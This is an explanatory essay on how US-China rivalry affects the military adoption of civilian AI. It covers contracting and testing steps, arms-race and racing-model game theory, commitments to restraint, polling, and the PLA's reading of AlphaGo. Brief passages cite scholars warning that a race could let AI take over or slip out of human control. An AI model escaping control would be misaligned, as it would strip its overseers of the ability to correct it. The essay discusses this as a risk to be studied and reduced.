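# US-China competition, cooperation and the military use of civilian AI

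## How civilian AI becomes military AI, and what rivalry has to do with it

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces use for any purpose, from office work and intelligence analysis to targeting and weapons. The United States and China are the two leading developers of AI, and each regards the other as its main military competitor. Both take much of their military AI from civilian companies and universities, whose language models, image-recognition software and drones are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. American officials often cite the rivalry with China as a reason to speed up this transfer, and scholars in both countries have proposed agreements to limit its dangers. It is less clear how much the rivalry speeds up the transfer.

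### Military AI and its civilian origins

*China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* (Qi, 2026) lists logistics, training and command alongside weapons as military uses of AI, and sorts the uses by level. In combat units, AI speeds up the processing of intelligence and shortens the time between spotting a target and firing on it. Commanders of larger operations can use it to merge information from many sources. At the strategic level, it might help one side find the other's nuclear forces. Qi, who teaches international relations at Peking University, sees the deepest effects on US-China relations at this level.

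Much of the AI that militaries use began as civilian technology, largely because companies spend far more on AI than militaries do. According to *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, industry produced nearly 90 percent of the notable AI models of 2024, and companies invested more than $250 billion in AI that year. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre 2021) cites an estimate of $5 billion for US military research and development on AI in fiscal year 2020. The years differ, but the gap is wide, and armed forces that want the best models have to go to the companies that make them. They can use these civilian models because AI is a general-purpose technology, which Scharre likens more to electricity than to a missile. For example, a model that summarizes legal contracts can also summarize intercepted messages.

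### The steps from a civilian model to military use

Military adoption is the process by which armed forces bring a civilian product or research result into routine use. For a model that a company has already built, the process has roughly six steps, which often overlap: access, contract, adaptation to military data, security approval, testing and fielding.

An open-weight model is the easiest kind for a military to get, because anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. With a closed model, the company has to agree to serve the military. American policy aims to speed up this step for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, President Trump gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their purchasing so that their staff would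 no longer have weaker models than the public.

Faster contracting would probably save the most time. Officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs told GAO that a contract under the ordinary federal rules can take two years to award. The Pentagon can avoid most of those rules by using an "other transaction agreement", which Congress allows for research, prototypes and follow-on production. In July 2025 it signed such agreements with four leading AI companies, each worth up to $200 million. An agency can also order under an existing contract, but it must then accept that contract's terms. The federal disaster agency, FEMA, ordered a planning tool this way because a new contract would have missed its deadlines. As a result, it could not require the vendor to keep testing the tool after the award.

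Adaptation means fitting the model to military tasks, such as by training it further on drone footage or connecting it to classified databases. By September 2026, Pentagon officials were describing early deployments of frontier models tuned for military use (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Orders from leadership achieve less at this stage because the work depends on engineers and rights to data. Officials at all five agencies in GAO's review complained of too little access to technical experts. The people running Maven, a program that applies computer vision to military imagery, had trouble working out which data and intellectual property rights they needed.

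An official must authorize a system before it can operate on a government network, and this step can delay even a famous product with strong political backing. In June 2026, OpenAI expected ChatGPT to reach GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for AI tools, within weeks (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*). It arrived on August 31, only for unclassified work, after what *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) described as months of security testing. That was almost three months after Trump told agencies to make frontier models available "without delay". The US Army has since opened Project Gatekeeper to accredit vendors' software faster. The Army plans to add frontier models to speed up the security checks further, as *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models* (Mitchell, 2026)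 reported in October.

Security approval establishes whether a system is safe to connect, but not whether it works under the conditions in which soldiers will use it. That requires testing, where haste is most dangerous. Some experimental and research contracts may not require any testing or risk assessment. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, considers this a serious gap because she thinks commercial models pose a greater security threat than purpose-built ones. The services can save time without dropping tests. In a separate review of weapons programs, GAO urged them to involve testers when they plan a purchase and to test repeatedly during development. Under schedule pressure, the managers of the V-22 Osprey, a tiltrotor aircraft, ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of one aerodynamic hazard. Scharre recounts that the same hazard later caused a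 crash that killed 19 servicemembers.

A military can field software very quickly, whereas drones must first be manufactured. GenAI.mil had almost 1.7 million users by the start of July 2026 (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). Two months later, the Pentagon was opening ChatGPT and Grok to 3 million military and civilian workers (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to*). User counts overstate adoption, however, because they include people who tried a chatbot once.

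A government in a hurry can therefore save the most time, with the fewest drawbacks, by speeding up contracts and security paperwork. It can save less time on adaptation, and skipping tests may cause problems later. A slow program can also have rushed stages. The F-35 fighter went into production before its first test flight, yet Scharre counts 25 years from the first concept to the first operational deployment.

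### Arms race, security dilemma and race framing

Political scientists tend to define an arms race more strictly than newspapers, which use the term for almost any competition over AI. Scharre uses a definition that Michael Wallace published in 1979, in which the military spending of two or more states grows abnormally fast at the same time because of pressure from the rival rather than domestic forces. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation. In an arms race it exceeds 10 percent and may reach 25.

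By that standard Scharre found no AI arms race in 2021, because the $5 billion he estimated was about 0.7 percent of the US defense budget. In a podcast interview with Rodriguez he put the share at roughly 1 percent and described an "adoption competition", in which the advantage goes to the organization that is better at absorbing the technology. But these spending figures are getting old. The Pentagon's request for fiscal year 2027 includes $53.6 billion for its Drone Dominance initiative, according to *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026). Much of that would go to aircraft, defenses against drones, and logistics. The item probably closest to AI itself, "collaborative autonomy", comes to $4.5 billion. If Congress grants the request, the 2020 figures will no longer be enough to dismiss the American half of an arms race. Wallace's other conditions,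 similar growth in China and rivalry as the cause, would still need evidence.

Broad economic competition in AI differs from military competition. When an American company takes customers from a Chinese one, it gains revenue, but neither country's army immediately becomes stronger or weaker. CEPA, a policy institute in Washington, argues that the leading companies are not building weapons and that revenue and market share are the best measures of their success. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports broad agreement among scholars that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, although it could contain one in military applications. Economic competition can still help armed forces, because companies competing for civilian customers produce better and cheaper models, which armed forces can then buy. This would happen even if neither government were concerned about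 the other's army.

A security dilemma arises when the steps one state takes to protect itself make another feel less safe and respond in kind. This can happen without runaway spending. Suppose the United States automates part of its air defense to react faster. Chinese planners see a force that could act before their own commanders can, so they automate too, and the Americans end up no safer. The political scientist Charles Glaser has pointed out that the harm comes from the response. If China did not react, the first step might simply deter an attack. Qi doubts that the concept covers the whole relationship, because he thinks both countries want to shift the balance in their own favor as well as protect themselves. If he is right, reassurance alone will not calm the competition, since fear is only part of what drives it.

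Race framing describes AI as a contest that one country will win and its rival will lose. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 was titled "Winning the Race" and compared the contest to the space race. Arbel and Tokson (2026) object in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that AI has no finish line comparable to the Moon landing. They also warn that the framing can create the contest it describes, because each country reads the other's accelerated investment as a sign of aggressive intent. This is a plausible account of how talk might produce a security dilemma, but the paper does not measure how fast either military adopted AI.

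Politicians can also use talk of a race with China to support domestic goals. When Senator Ted Cruz announced a 2025 hearing, he argued that America would beat China by out-innovating it, not by burdening developers with European-style rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites this among many examples. A politician who wants lighter regulation anyway has good reason to mention China. The June memorandum is more ambiguous. Without naming China, Trump promised a "decisive and enduring AI advantage" and complained that competitors had kept deploying military AI, but he also blamed earlier administrations for bureaucracy and for dependence on single vendors.

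### Military-civil fusion and commercial contracting

Military-civil fusion is the Chinese policy of drawing civilian companies, universities and technology into military modernization. China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), long bought their equipment from state-owned firms that faced little competition, and Chinese leaders turned to civilian suppliers partly because those firms were inefficient. The term dates from the late 1990s. Xi Jinping gave the policy more weight in January 2017 by creating a central commission to run it, and AI has been one of the policy's priorities. Records of what the PLA buys are better evidence of whether the policy works than the fact that it exists.

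The United States pursues much the same goal through commercial contracting. Federal rules now generally require agencies to buy commercial products and services where they can, and the June memorandum directs the security agencies to adapt commercial or open-source AI. Chinese researchers have studied American institutions as models for fusion, including the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying from technology companies. The main difference is that Chinese authorities can demand help from companies in ways that American authorities usually cannot. An American company can decline to sell, though the memorandum also directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies.

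The US and Chinese governments were both trying to bring civilian technology into their militaries before anyone spoke of an AI race, so the existence of arrangements for doing this isn't evidence that the race produced them. A change in the pace of these arrangements after the race began would be better evidence.

### Two kinds of cooperation

"Cooperation" can mean agreements that restrain the military use of AI, but also the exchange of science, goods and people. These can have opposite effects. A promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons rules out one use of AI, if both sides keep it. A joint research project, a shipment of chips or a student's move from one country to the other spreads knowledge and equipment that a military may end up using. Arbel and Tokson show how easily knowledge spreads between companies. Google published the design behind modern language models in 2017,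 and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. The Chinese company DeepSeek built some of its models on Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta.

Most proposals for restraint are modest. Confidence-building measures, such as hotlines and notifications, lower the risk that one side misreads the other, but they don't limit weapons. Qi proposes a channel for incidents involving AI, with a short template for sharing the time window, the affected sector, signs of spoofing, and the steps taken to contain the problem. Officials would use it to find out whether a dangerous anomaly was real and leave blame for later. Such a channel could slow military adoption only indirectly, by making each side less afraid of the other.

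Actual limits need verification, a way for each party to an agreement to check that the other is keeping it. This is unusually hard with AI because, as Scharre notes, inspectors can't count AI systems the way they count ships or ballistic missiles, and the same software may run in a bank and in a command post.

Some proposals fall between the two kinds. Qi suggests that the US and China might one day share limited information about how they test and validate military AI, to prevent accidents and misjudgment. But testing is one of the steps that slow deployment, so better methods could also help both militaries deploy systems sooner.

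### How to judge the cases

Seven episodes between 2016 and December 2026 bear on the question, from the AlphaGo program's victories at the board game Go to the understandings that Trump and Xi reached in 2026. In each, what officials said about the rival matters, and so does when they said it, because a warning about China may help explain a decision that came after it but may only help win support for one already made. Speed can be judged from dates, especially the time between a product's civilian release and its routine military use, and from which steps became shorter.

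Several other causes could produce the same speed. Wars create urgent demand for AI, but they also use up money that could pay for it. Lackey (2026), in *The Pentagon’s AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, argues that the war with Iran drained the operations and maintenance accounts from which American commands buy most of their AI software. The White House's emergency request of $87.6 billion would ease the pressure on those accounts, but it included no dedicated money for AI software, which would still have to compete with training and maintenance. Lackey acknowledges that his company sells such software, but a war can still delay one kind of AI while it speeds up another. Technology also gets cheaper and better whatever governments do. According to Arbel and Tokson, DeepSeek matched OpenAI's new approach to reasoning models within four months of seeing that it worked. An army that adopts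 a model soon after such an advance may be doing so simply because the model has just become worth buying.

Domestic politics and profit are harder to separate from rivalry, because the people who act on them tend to talk about the rival. Chatham House (2026) describes a boom in dual-use and defense technology and the rise of "patriotic tech", which blurs the line between civilian and military business. Investors in these companies expect returns, and many of the companies depend on government contracts to earn them. Their executives may sincerely fear China, but they may also have sold the same product without the rivalry. Where the evidence allows, the best way to test whether rivalry mattered is to look at a military that was offered the same technology but had a different enemy, or at a period when the technology was available but talk of a race had not begun.

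## The argument that rivalry speeds military use and cooperation slows it

According to this argument, leaders who think of AI as a race expect the rival to rush, so they rush too, saving time by cutting tests and safeguards. The rival notices and becomes more certain that it was right to hurry. Advocates of cooperation hope to reverse this process by giving each side grounds to believe that the other is holding back.

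Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) made an early version of this argument in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*. They wrote in late 2017, when China was announcing its ambition to lead the world in AI and companies were competing for a small pool of researchers. They accepted that race rhetoric reflected these real changes in strategy, but they assessed its dangers separately from those of an actual race. Talk of a race might lead governments to cut corners on safety, or make conflict more likely, before any race existed. Scharre applied the idea to weapons in *Foreign Affairs* (2019). He argued that the perception of a race would make everyone rush unsafe systems into use, and that this, rather than falling behind, was the real danger for each country.

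Most of the theory deals with countries that get ahead by taking risks. Faster contracting is a different kind of haste, and it does not necessarily make a military less careful.

### A model of racing teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this kind of haste mathematically. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins, so a weak team can beat a strong one by skipping precautions. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

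A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins when e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Suppose that the n teams know nothing about anyone's capability, even their own. They all choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to the team and losing is worth s(1 − e), a difference of se, so the expected gain is εse/μ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case it would now win with a less safe system, an expected loss of ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, which happens at s = μ/(en). If that figure is above 1, they choose complete safety.

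The probability of disaster, 1 − s, therefore rises with enmity and with the number of teams. When e and μ are both 1, the probability is 1/2 for two teams and 4/5 for five. A higher μ lowers the probability, because skill then decides the race and a team gains little by taking fewer safety precautions.

Knowing more about a rival can lead a team to take more risk. If every team knows every capability and the leader is ahead by a gap Δ, the runner-up can overtake only by setting its safety more than Δ below the leader's level, s. Winning would then be worth just under s − Δ to the runner-up, while losing is worth s(1 − e). Overtaking is no longer worthwhile once the leader's safety is down to Δ/e, so the leader chooses that level. The closer the rival is, the more risk the leader takes. A team that can't tell whether the race is close doesn't have this reason to cut its precautions so far.

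The paper's formulas give these probabilities of disaster for two teams when μ is 1:

| What the teams know | High enmity (e = 1) | Lower enmity (e = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1/2 | 0 |
| Only their own capability | 2/3 | 5/9 |
| Everyone's capability | 2/3 | 5/12 |

Ignorance is safest in both columns, which is a problem for the case for transparency between rivals. When enmity is lower, however, full openness is safer than private knowledge. The model also concerns knowledge of capability, whereas a hotline for AI incidents, like the one Qi proposes, would carry information about accidents and intentions. Officials could use it without revealing who was ahead. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can make agreements harder to reach, and they suggest reducing enmity by building trust, merging projects and sharing discoveries. The model leaves out the possibility that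 shared discoveries could also end up in the rival's weapons.

The model fits military adoption only loosely. In the model, one winner takes the only prize, but an army that fields a logistics tool six months late loses nothing decisive. The model fits better where fielding a tool first could decide a battle, as with software that finds targets faster than the enemy can move them.

The American atomic bomb program partly illustrates this argument. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) notes that worries about a possible catastrophe persisted until the first atomic test, Trinity, in 1945, and that fear of a German bomb was part of the reason for building one. Germany had surrendered about two months before the test, so fear of a rival seems to explain why the program began better than why it continued.

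### When beliefs about the rival matter

A smaller example makes it easier to see when talk can change a decision. Suppose the United States and China must each choose whether to rush a military AI system into service or hold it back for testing. The table gives each side's payoff for each combination of choices.

| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Rush | 4 | 1 |

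Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, use the same numbers at one stage of their argument, but warn that only the order of the payoffs means much. The payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by rushing whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both held back. If China holds back, the United States gets 4 by rushing and 3 by waiting. If China rushes, the United States gets 1 by rushing and 0 by waiting. With these payoffs, a US president who became certain that China would hold back would still rush, so what people say about China doesn't affect the decision.

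If each side can detect a rush quickly and match it, a side that rushes alone gets only a short lead, and its payoff falls from 4 to 2. This turns the situation into an assurance game, in which each side prefers to hold back if it is confident enough that the other will too. If one side thinks the other will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 3p on average, because it brings 3 if the other side also holds back and nothing otherwise. Rushing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. The two are equal when p is 1/2, and holding back is better when p is higher.

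Early warning can also help. If it gives the restrained side time to limit the damage when the other side rushes, raising the value of that outcome from 0 to 0.5, holding back is worth 3p + 0.5(1 − p). This equals the value of rushing, 1 + p, when p is 1/3, so a government does at least as well by holding back as long as it thinks the chance that the other side will rush is no more than 2/3.

Race framing matters in the assurance game because it changes p. If speeches and leaked assessments lower American confidence from 0.6 to 0.4, the United States will rush instead of holding back when the threshold is 1/2, but its choice will not change when the threshold is 1/3. Diplomats can therefore slow a race by building trust, or by reducing both the gains from rushing and the danger it poses to the other side, which requires no trust. Neither method is certain to work, because mutual rushing is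 also stable in the assurance game. If each government expects the other to rush, both will rush and receive a payoff of 1.

The example assumes that framing affects only beliefs, but it may also change the payoffs. A president who has promised to win a race could lose votes by waiting, which lowers the value of restraint whatever China does. In that case, talk of a race can do harm even in a prisoner's dilemma, by making mutual restraint harder to reach.

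### Why promises of restraint are hard to believe

A promise of restraint does little to raise p, because a government that planned to rush would make the same promise. Political scientists therefore look for costly signals, which are actions that convey information or change a state's incentives because the state must give something up to take them. Mobilizing troops is a standard example, since a bluffing state has less reason to make that sacrifice. A commitment is credible if rivals believe that the state will keep it.

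In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could persuade other countries that it would not use a large lead in AI to threaten their survival. They argue that such reassurance would serve American interests, because a frightened rival might attack before the lead became decisive. One method is "tying hands", in which a government arranges to face a penalty later if it breaks its promise. For instance, a president could publicly stake America's reputation on a promise to respect other countries' sovereignty. In the worked example, if the government that broke the promise first lost 2 in reputation, its payoff from rushing alone would fall from 4 to 2, as it does with quick detection.

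Patell and Guest see two obstacles, which they call the power-shift and type-shift problems. A power shift changes what a state can gain by cheating. If more advanced AI raised the lone rusher's payoff from 4 to 10, a penalty of 2 would still leave 8, more than the 3 from mutual restraint. An aggressive government could keep its promises for years and break them when it became strong enough. The usual penalties might also weaken. American voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, and foreign governments punish broken promises in later dealings, which a dominant country may not need.

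A type shift changes what the state wants. Elections replace leaders, and leaders who stay in office may become more ambitious as dominance comes within reach. China could believe the current American president and still doubt the next one. The same problem applies to the understandings Trump and Xi reached in 2026.

These problems are worst when a rival is certain that the United States will gain overwhelming power. Patell and Guest think reassurance is easier when the rival is unsure whether such power is possible, whether the United States will get it, or whether the United States would abuse it, because a small increase in confidence may be enough. They also discuss "foreclosure guarantees", steps that would make the abuse difficult or impossible, though some would need technology that does not yet exist. The stakes are lower for most military AI in use today. Better maintenance scheduling,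 for example, would not give a country overwhelming power, so modest penalties could make a promise about such systems credible if the other side could find out about violations.

### The case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) is against a country's own interest, even if a rival is racing or soon will be. They define AGI as AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every cognitive task. They grant most of what advocates of racing believe: that AGI may come soon, that controlling it could give one country the power to dominate all others, and that it matters greatly which country that is.

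Their main reason is that a race makes several catastrophes more likely. Technical work on alignment, which aims to make AI act as its designers intend, might prevent a takeover by AI, but it would not by itself stop a ruler from misusing obedient AI or a frightened state from starting a preventive war. Those dangers call for laws and agreements, which take time. A race also makes safety tests less useful, because a test helps only if someone can stop a project that fails it. The same applies to weapons programs, where managers under deadline pressure may field a system they know is faulty.

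They also think the prize is less certain than it looks, because a country might need to be many steps ahead to dominate the others, and its rivals could steal its models or sabotage its data centers. They therefore lower the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 3, equal to the payoff from mutual restraint, and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is true only in the sense that racing is no longer strictly dominant. It still does as well as holding back against a restrained rival, and better against a racing rival (1 instead of 0), so a government with the slightest doubt about its rival's restraint would race.

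Their case depends more on the claim that each side influences the other. A country that races may convince its rival that restraint is hopeless and so bring about the race it feared. Holding back keeps other tools available, including inspections, sanctions on violators and threats to disable a dangerous project. They concede that such a threat could provoke the war it was meant to prevent. In 2025 they did not believe that an AGI race had begun, because governments were investing relatively little in frontier systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models were open-weight.

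*Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues against the belief, which it calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", that removing safety rules to stay ahead gives a country lasting security. It reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. It also argues that rules don't slow companies much, since clear rules can reduce the legal uncertainty that makes firms hesitate. The shrinking gap is good evidence against sacrificing safety for a lead in models, but it may also give armed forces a reason to hurry. If both militaries can get equally good models within months, they are left competing over adoption, as Scharre described.

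Of these works, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, make the most direct claim about military use. They warn that a country that races could lose the race, trigger a war, or lose control of AI. They argue that a race would speed the development of military AI and leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis. It might also leave both sides confident of victory, because AI's effect on the balance of power is hard to judge. For the claim about speed, they rely on the 2025 paper by two of the three. That paper argues, plausibly, that armed forces could use general AI directly or use it to speed up work on weapons, but it does not measure either effect, and the size of the effect is unknown.

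Rendall and colleagues also judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. If they are right, p is higher than American rhetoric suggests. But a country could stay out of that race and still rapidly equip its army with ordinary AI, so their judgment does not settle how China will behave in the military competition.

### The case for staying ahead

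Supporters of rapid American military use of AI can accept that haste is dangerous and still argue that falling behind is worse. A government that expects to lose a war has less reason to start one, so a clear American lead could keep the peace. On this view, delaying for safety may also be dangerous, because it weakens deterrence just when a rival is deciding whether to use force.

This view has support in both American parties. In *The Tech High Ground* (2026), Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, calls technology the central front of the competition with China and argues that great powers prevail by adapting. In *The AI Grand Bargain*, Buchanan and Collins (2025) set out what they think America needs to win "the innovation race". American Global Strategies (2026), a consultancy co-founded by one of Trump's former national security advisers, considers AI leadership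 essential to both national security and global stability. The firm quotes the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, according to which the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain military benefits.

In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that developing AGI faster could aid strategic stability. The most dangerous time may be the period before AGI arrives, when nobody knows who is ahead or what the technology can do. If so, a country that develops AGI slowly prolongs the danger. Miles Brundage argues against unbridled competition in the same collection. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, knowing who is ahead tends to increase risk-taking, so Kreps's argument needs another reason why this knowledge would calm both sides, such as a lead too large for the weaker country to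 challenge.

The difficulty of checking restraint gives supporters of speed a separate argument. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors distinguished two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, which looked identical from outside. A treaty banned only the SS-20, so experts built a detector that told them apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off. No comparable measurement can establish what a military AI system will do. Researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks do not yet have methods that experts everywhere would accept as conclusive.

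If neither side can detect a violation, neither can match it in time. A country that rushes alone still gets a payoff of 4, so the two countries remain in a prisoner's dilemma even if their leaders speak warmly. This conclusion seems to me too broad to apply to every kind of military AI.

Satellites and spies can watch the factories, parts and training grounds that drone fleets need. Software that ranks targets is much harder to observe, and it would be harder still for one country to learn whether the other had skipped a test. Fujimoto and Benz want AI researchers to develop better verification methods, and they see confidence-building measures as useful in the meantime.

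Supporters of speed also argue that China will modernize its forces whatever America does. Military-civil fusion is older than the current talk of an AI race, which somewhat supports their argument. In the worked example, a government that is sure its rival will rush sets p at 0 and should rush in either game. But even if China is certain to modernize, it could do so faster when it feels threatened. If American behavior made no difference to the pace, rivalry would explain little of China's military adoption of AI, and American restraint would not slow it.

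### Disagreement over whether a race exists

Some critics of race framing accept most of its claims about competition but reject the idea of a single finish line. In *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), Colin Kahl, a former head of policy at the Pentagon, objects that Washington treats AI as a contest with one end point and one victor. He argues that the two countries are not converging on the same path to leadership. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre count at least five races, one of which is to integrate AI into national security organizations. Kahl's argument is therefore compatible with a real contest in military adoption, and a reader could take it as a reason to speed up that adoption.

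oiip's *The Great AI Game*, from an Austrian institute for international affairs, comes closer to the White House's view. It describes AI as "genuinely first-past-the-post" for the United States and China, and points to frontier models, computing power and talent as the things that count. Most other states cannot hope to control all of these and must decide how to manage their dependence. This is a claim about technological leadership and leaves military adoption aside.

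Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing worries more about how talk of a race affects trust. In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao shares Arbel and Tokson's concern that each country will misread the other's moves as hostile, and adds that such talk makes officials reluctant to share information about risks. An AI malfunction may also look like an attack and leave little time to find out which it was. Xiao proposes small steps, such as joint exercises on system failures and talks to agree on terms, instead of a grand bargain.

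The two countries may disagree about the order of those steps. Xiao (2026) writes in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* that Western governments tend to think rules and transparency build trust, while Chinese officials more often regard trust as a condition for cooperating. In the example, American negotiators would offer inspections to raise p, while Chinese negotiators would want p to be high before they accepted inspections. To avoid this problem, Xiao proposes cooperation that aims only to reduce miscalculation. Xiao traces the turn toward rivalry mainly to American policy, but American officials give a different account.

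### Studies of race talk and public opinion

Researchers have counted how often the press describes AI as a race and tested how such messages affect opinion. None of the studies below measures how fast an armed force bought, tested or fielded anything.

In 2020 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) searched more than 4,000 articles published by Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs between 2012 and 2019. CSET's *Mainframes* found that the number of articles describing AI as a competition grew, but their share of all AI articles peaked in 2015. Most of these articles used the idea of competition to explain events. Among Americans who used it to argue for change, the largest groups came from technology companies, the Senate and the Defense Department. The Defense Department used race language again in its 2026 order to field commercial AI quickly.

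*Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021) repeated the exercise on a much larger scale. It found 125,567 articles mentioning AI in American news sources between 2012 and 2020, and 1,702 uses of the competition frame. In 2020 the frame appeared in 1.3 percent of AI articles, more than any of the three other frames tracked, such as "killer robots". The study counted mentions of AI near words like "battle" or "rivalry", so it also included mentions of companies competing for customers. PR Newswire, which distributes press releases, had the most uses of any source. The figures are therefore a poor guide to how much Americans were hearing about China, and they end before most of the rapid military adoption of language models.

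A few well-placed messages may matter more than the total number. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, attended Trump's inauguration in 2025 and the next day ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that the story of an AI race benefits the companies that promote it. The advertisement is evidence of what Wang wanted, but not of how it affected the Pentagon's actions.

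Survey experiments come closer to testing cause and effect, because researchers assign the messages at random. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,000 American adults in 2018. In the experiment described in their chapter *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, some respondents read that America should invest heavily to stay ahead of China. Others read that an arms race could cause a catastrophic war, with either a quotation from Elon Musk or an appeal by Stephen Hawking to use AI for all humanity. Only the Musk version clearly changed opinion. By the chapter's measure, agreement that America should invest more in military AI was 27 percent lower among respondents who read it.

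The message about staying ahead had little effect, but this doesn't show that race framing is harmless. All participants, including those who read no article, were first told that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning, so the experiment compared different messages about a race without testing the effect of mentioning one. Respondents also saw less conflict between racing and cooperating than theorists do. On average they weakly supported both more military investment and more cooperation with China, and their answers to the two questions were almost unrelated.

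More recent polls give different impressions depending on the question. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 43 percent of Americans called it extremely or very important that their country lead the world in AI. In Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety* (2026), most of the 2,702 registered voters surveyed preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead to China. A politician could cite the Pew figure to argue for going faster and the Swartz survey to argue for slowing down.

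Public opinion on military AI depends on more than rivalry. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an experiment in seven countries, asked people to choose between packages of rules for AI. They preferred international to national regulation, and the preference was stronger for military AI than for AI in policing or the workplace. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Taiwan and the United States, about six military uses. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country. People with hawkish views on foreign policy were more favorable to military AI, but a belief that AI in general is beneficial predicted support better. These survey results are correlations and concern what the public will accept, but they suggest that AI's usefulness in civilian life could increase public support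 for its military use, even without a rival to fear.

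## AlphaGo and Project Maven, 2016 to 2018

Between 2016 and 2018, the Chinese and US militaries both took an interest in Google's AI. PLA officers studied AlphaGo's victories at Go and concluded that AI could help command a war. Under a Pentagon contract, Google helped analyze drone video for Project Maven until its employees objected.

### What the PLA saw in AlphaGo

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by the London laboratory Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, four games to one. It combined two neural networks, one that proposed promising moves and one that estimated who was winning, so it could concentrate on the most useful lines of play. It had learned from human games and then from playing against itself. In May 2017, at a summit in the Chinese town of Wuzhen, a newer version won all three of its games against Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked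 player.

AlphaGo's matches deeply shaped the PLA's thinking on AI, according to *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania, 2017), a review of Chinese military writing. The PLA usually draws lessons from foreign wars. The first match led to high-level seminars, and one commentator likened the board to a battlefield and the player to a commander. The Joint Staff Department, part of China's top military command, cited AlphaGo when it called for AI to support planning and command decisions. Other PLA writers hoped AI would speed up intelligence analysis and act as an opponent in training, using tactics no human expected.

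The PLA had its own reasons to find this attractive. It lacked recent combat experience and relied heavily on simulations. Its senior commanders also tended to distrust their subordinates, so software that helped them control a battle from above appealed to them. Kania points out that the same reluctance to delegate could make them unwilling to trust a machine.

Go is a poor guide to war in several respects. Both players see the whole board, the rules never change, and a program can play millions of practice games. A commander sees only part of the battlefield, and PLA researchers acknowledged that they lacked training data, especially about an opponent's forces. Kania found some "perhaps irrational enthusiasm" about AI in the PLA, but also writers who warned that AI was not all-powerful.

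Wargames were an easier place to start, because they have rules and can be repeated. In September 2017 the AI system CASIA-Prophet 1.0 beat human teams seven to one at a wargaming final held at the PLA's National Defense University. *Mastering the Digital Art of War* (2024) reports that the PLA took both AlphaGo and AI's victories at poker as evidence that AI could be useful in wargaming. China later developed AlphaWar, a wargaming system inspired by AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II. Tournaments and simulations are still some way from routine use by military staff.

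Some of the PLA's work on AI also began before AlphaGo. A team at the National University of Defense Technology had been trying to automate parts of military command since 2006. It had reportedly given a new system to some units by December 2015, three months before Lee Sedol's defeat. The speech-recognition company iFlytek had held a license to do business with the PLA since 2014.

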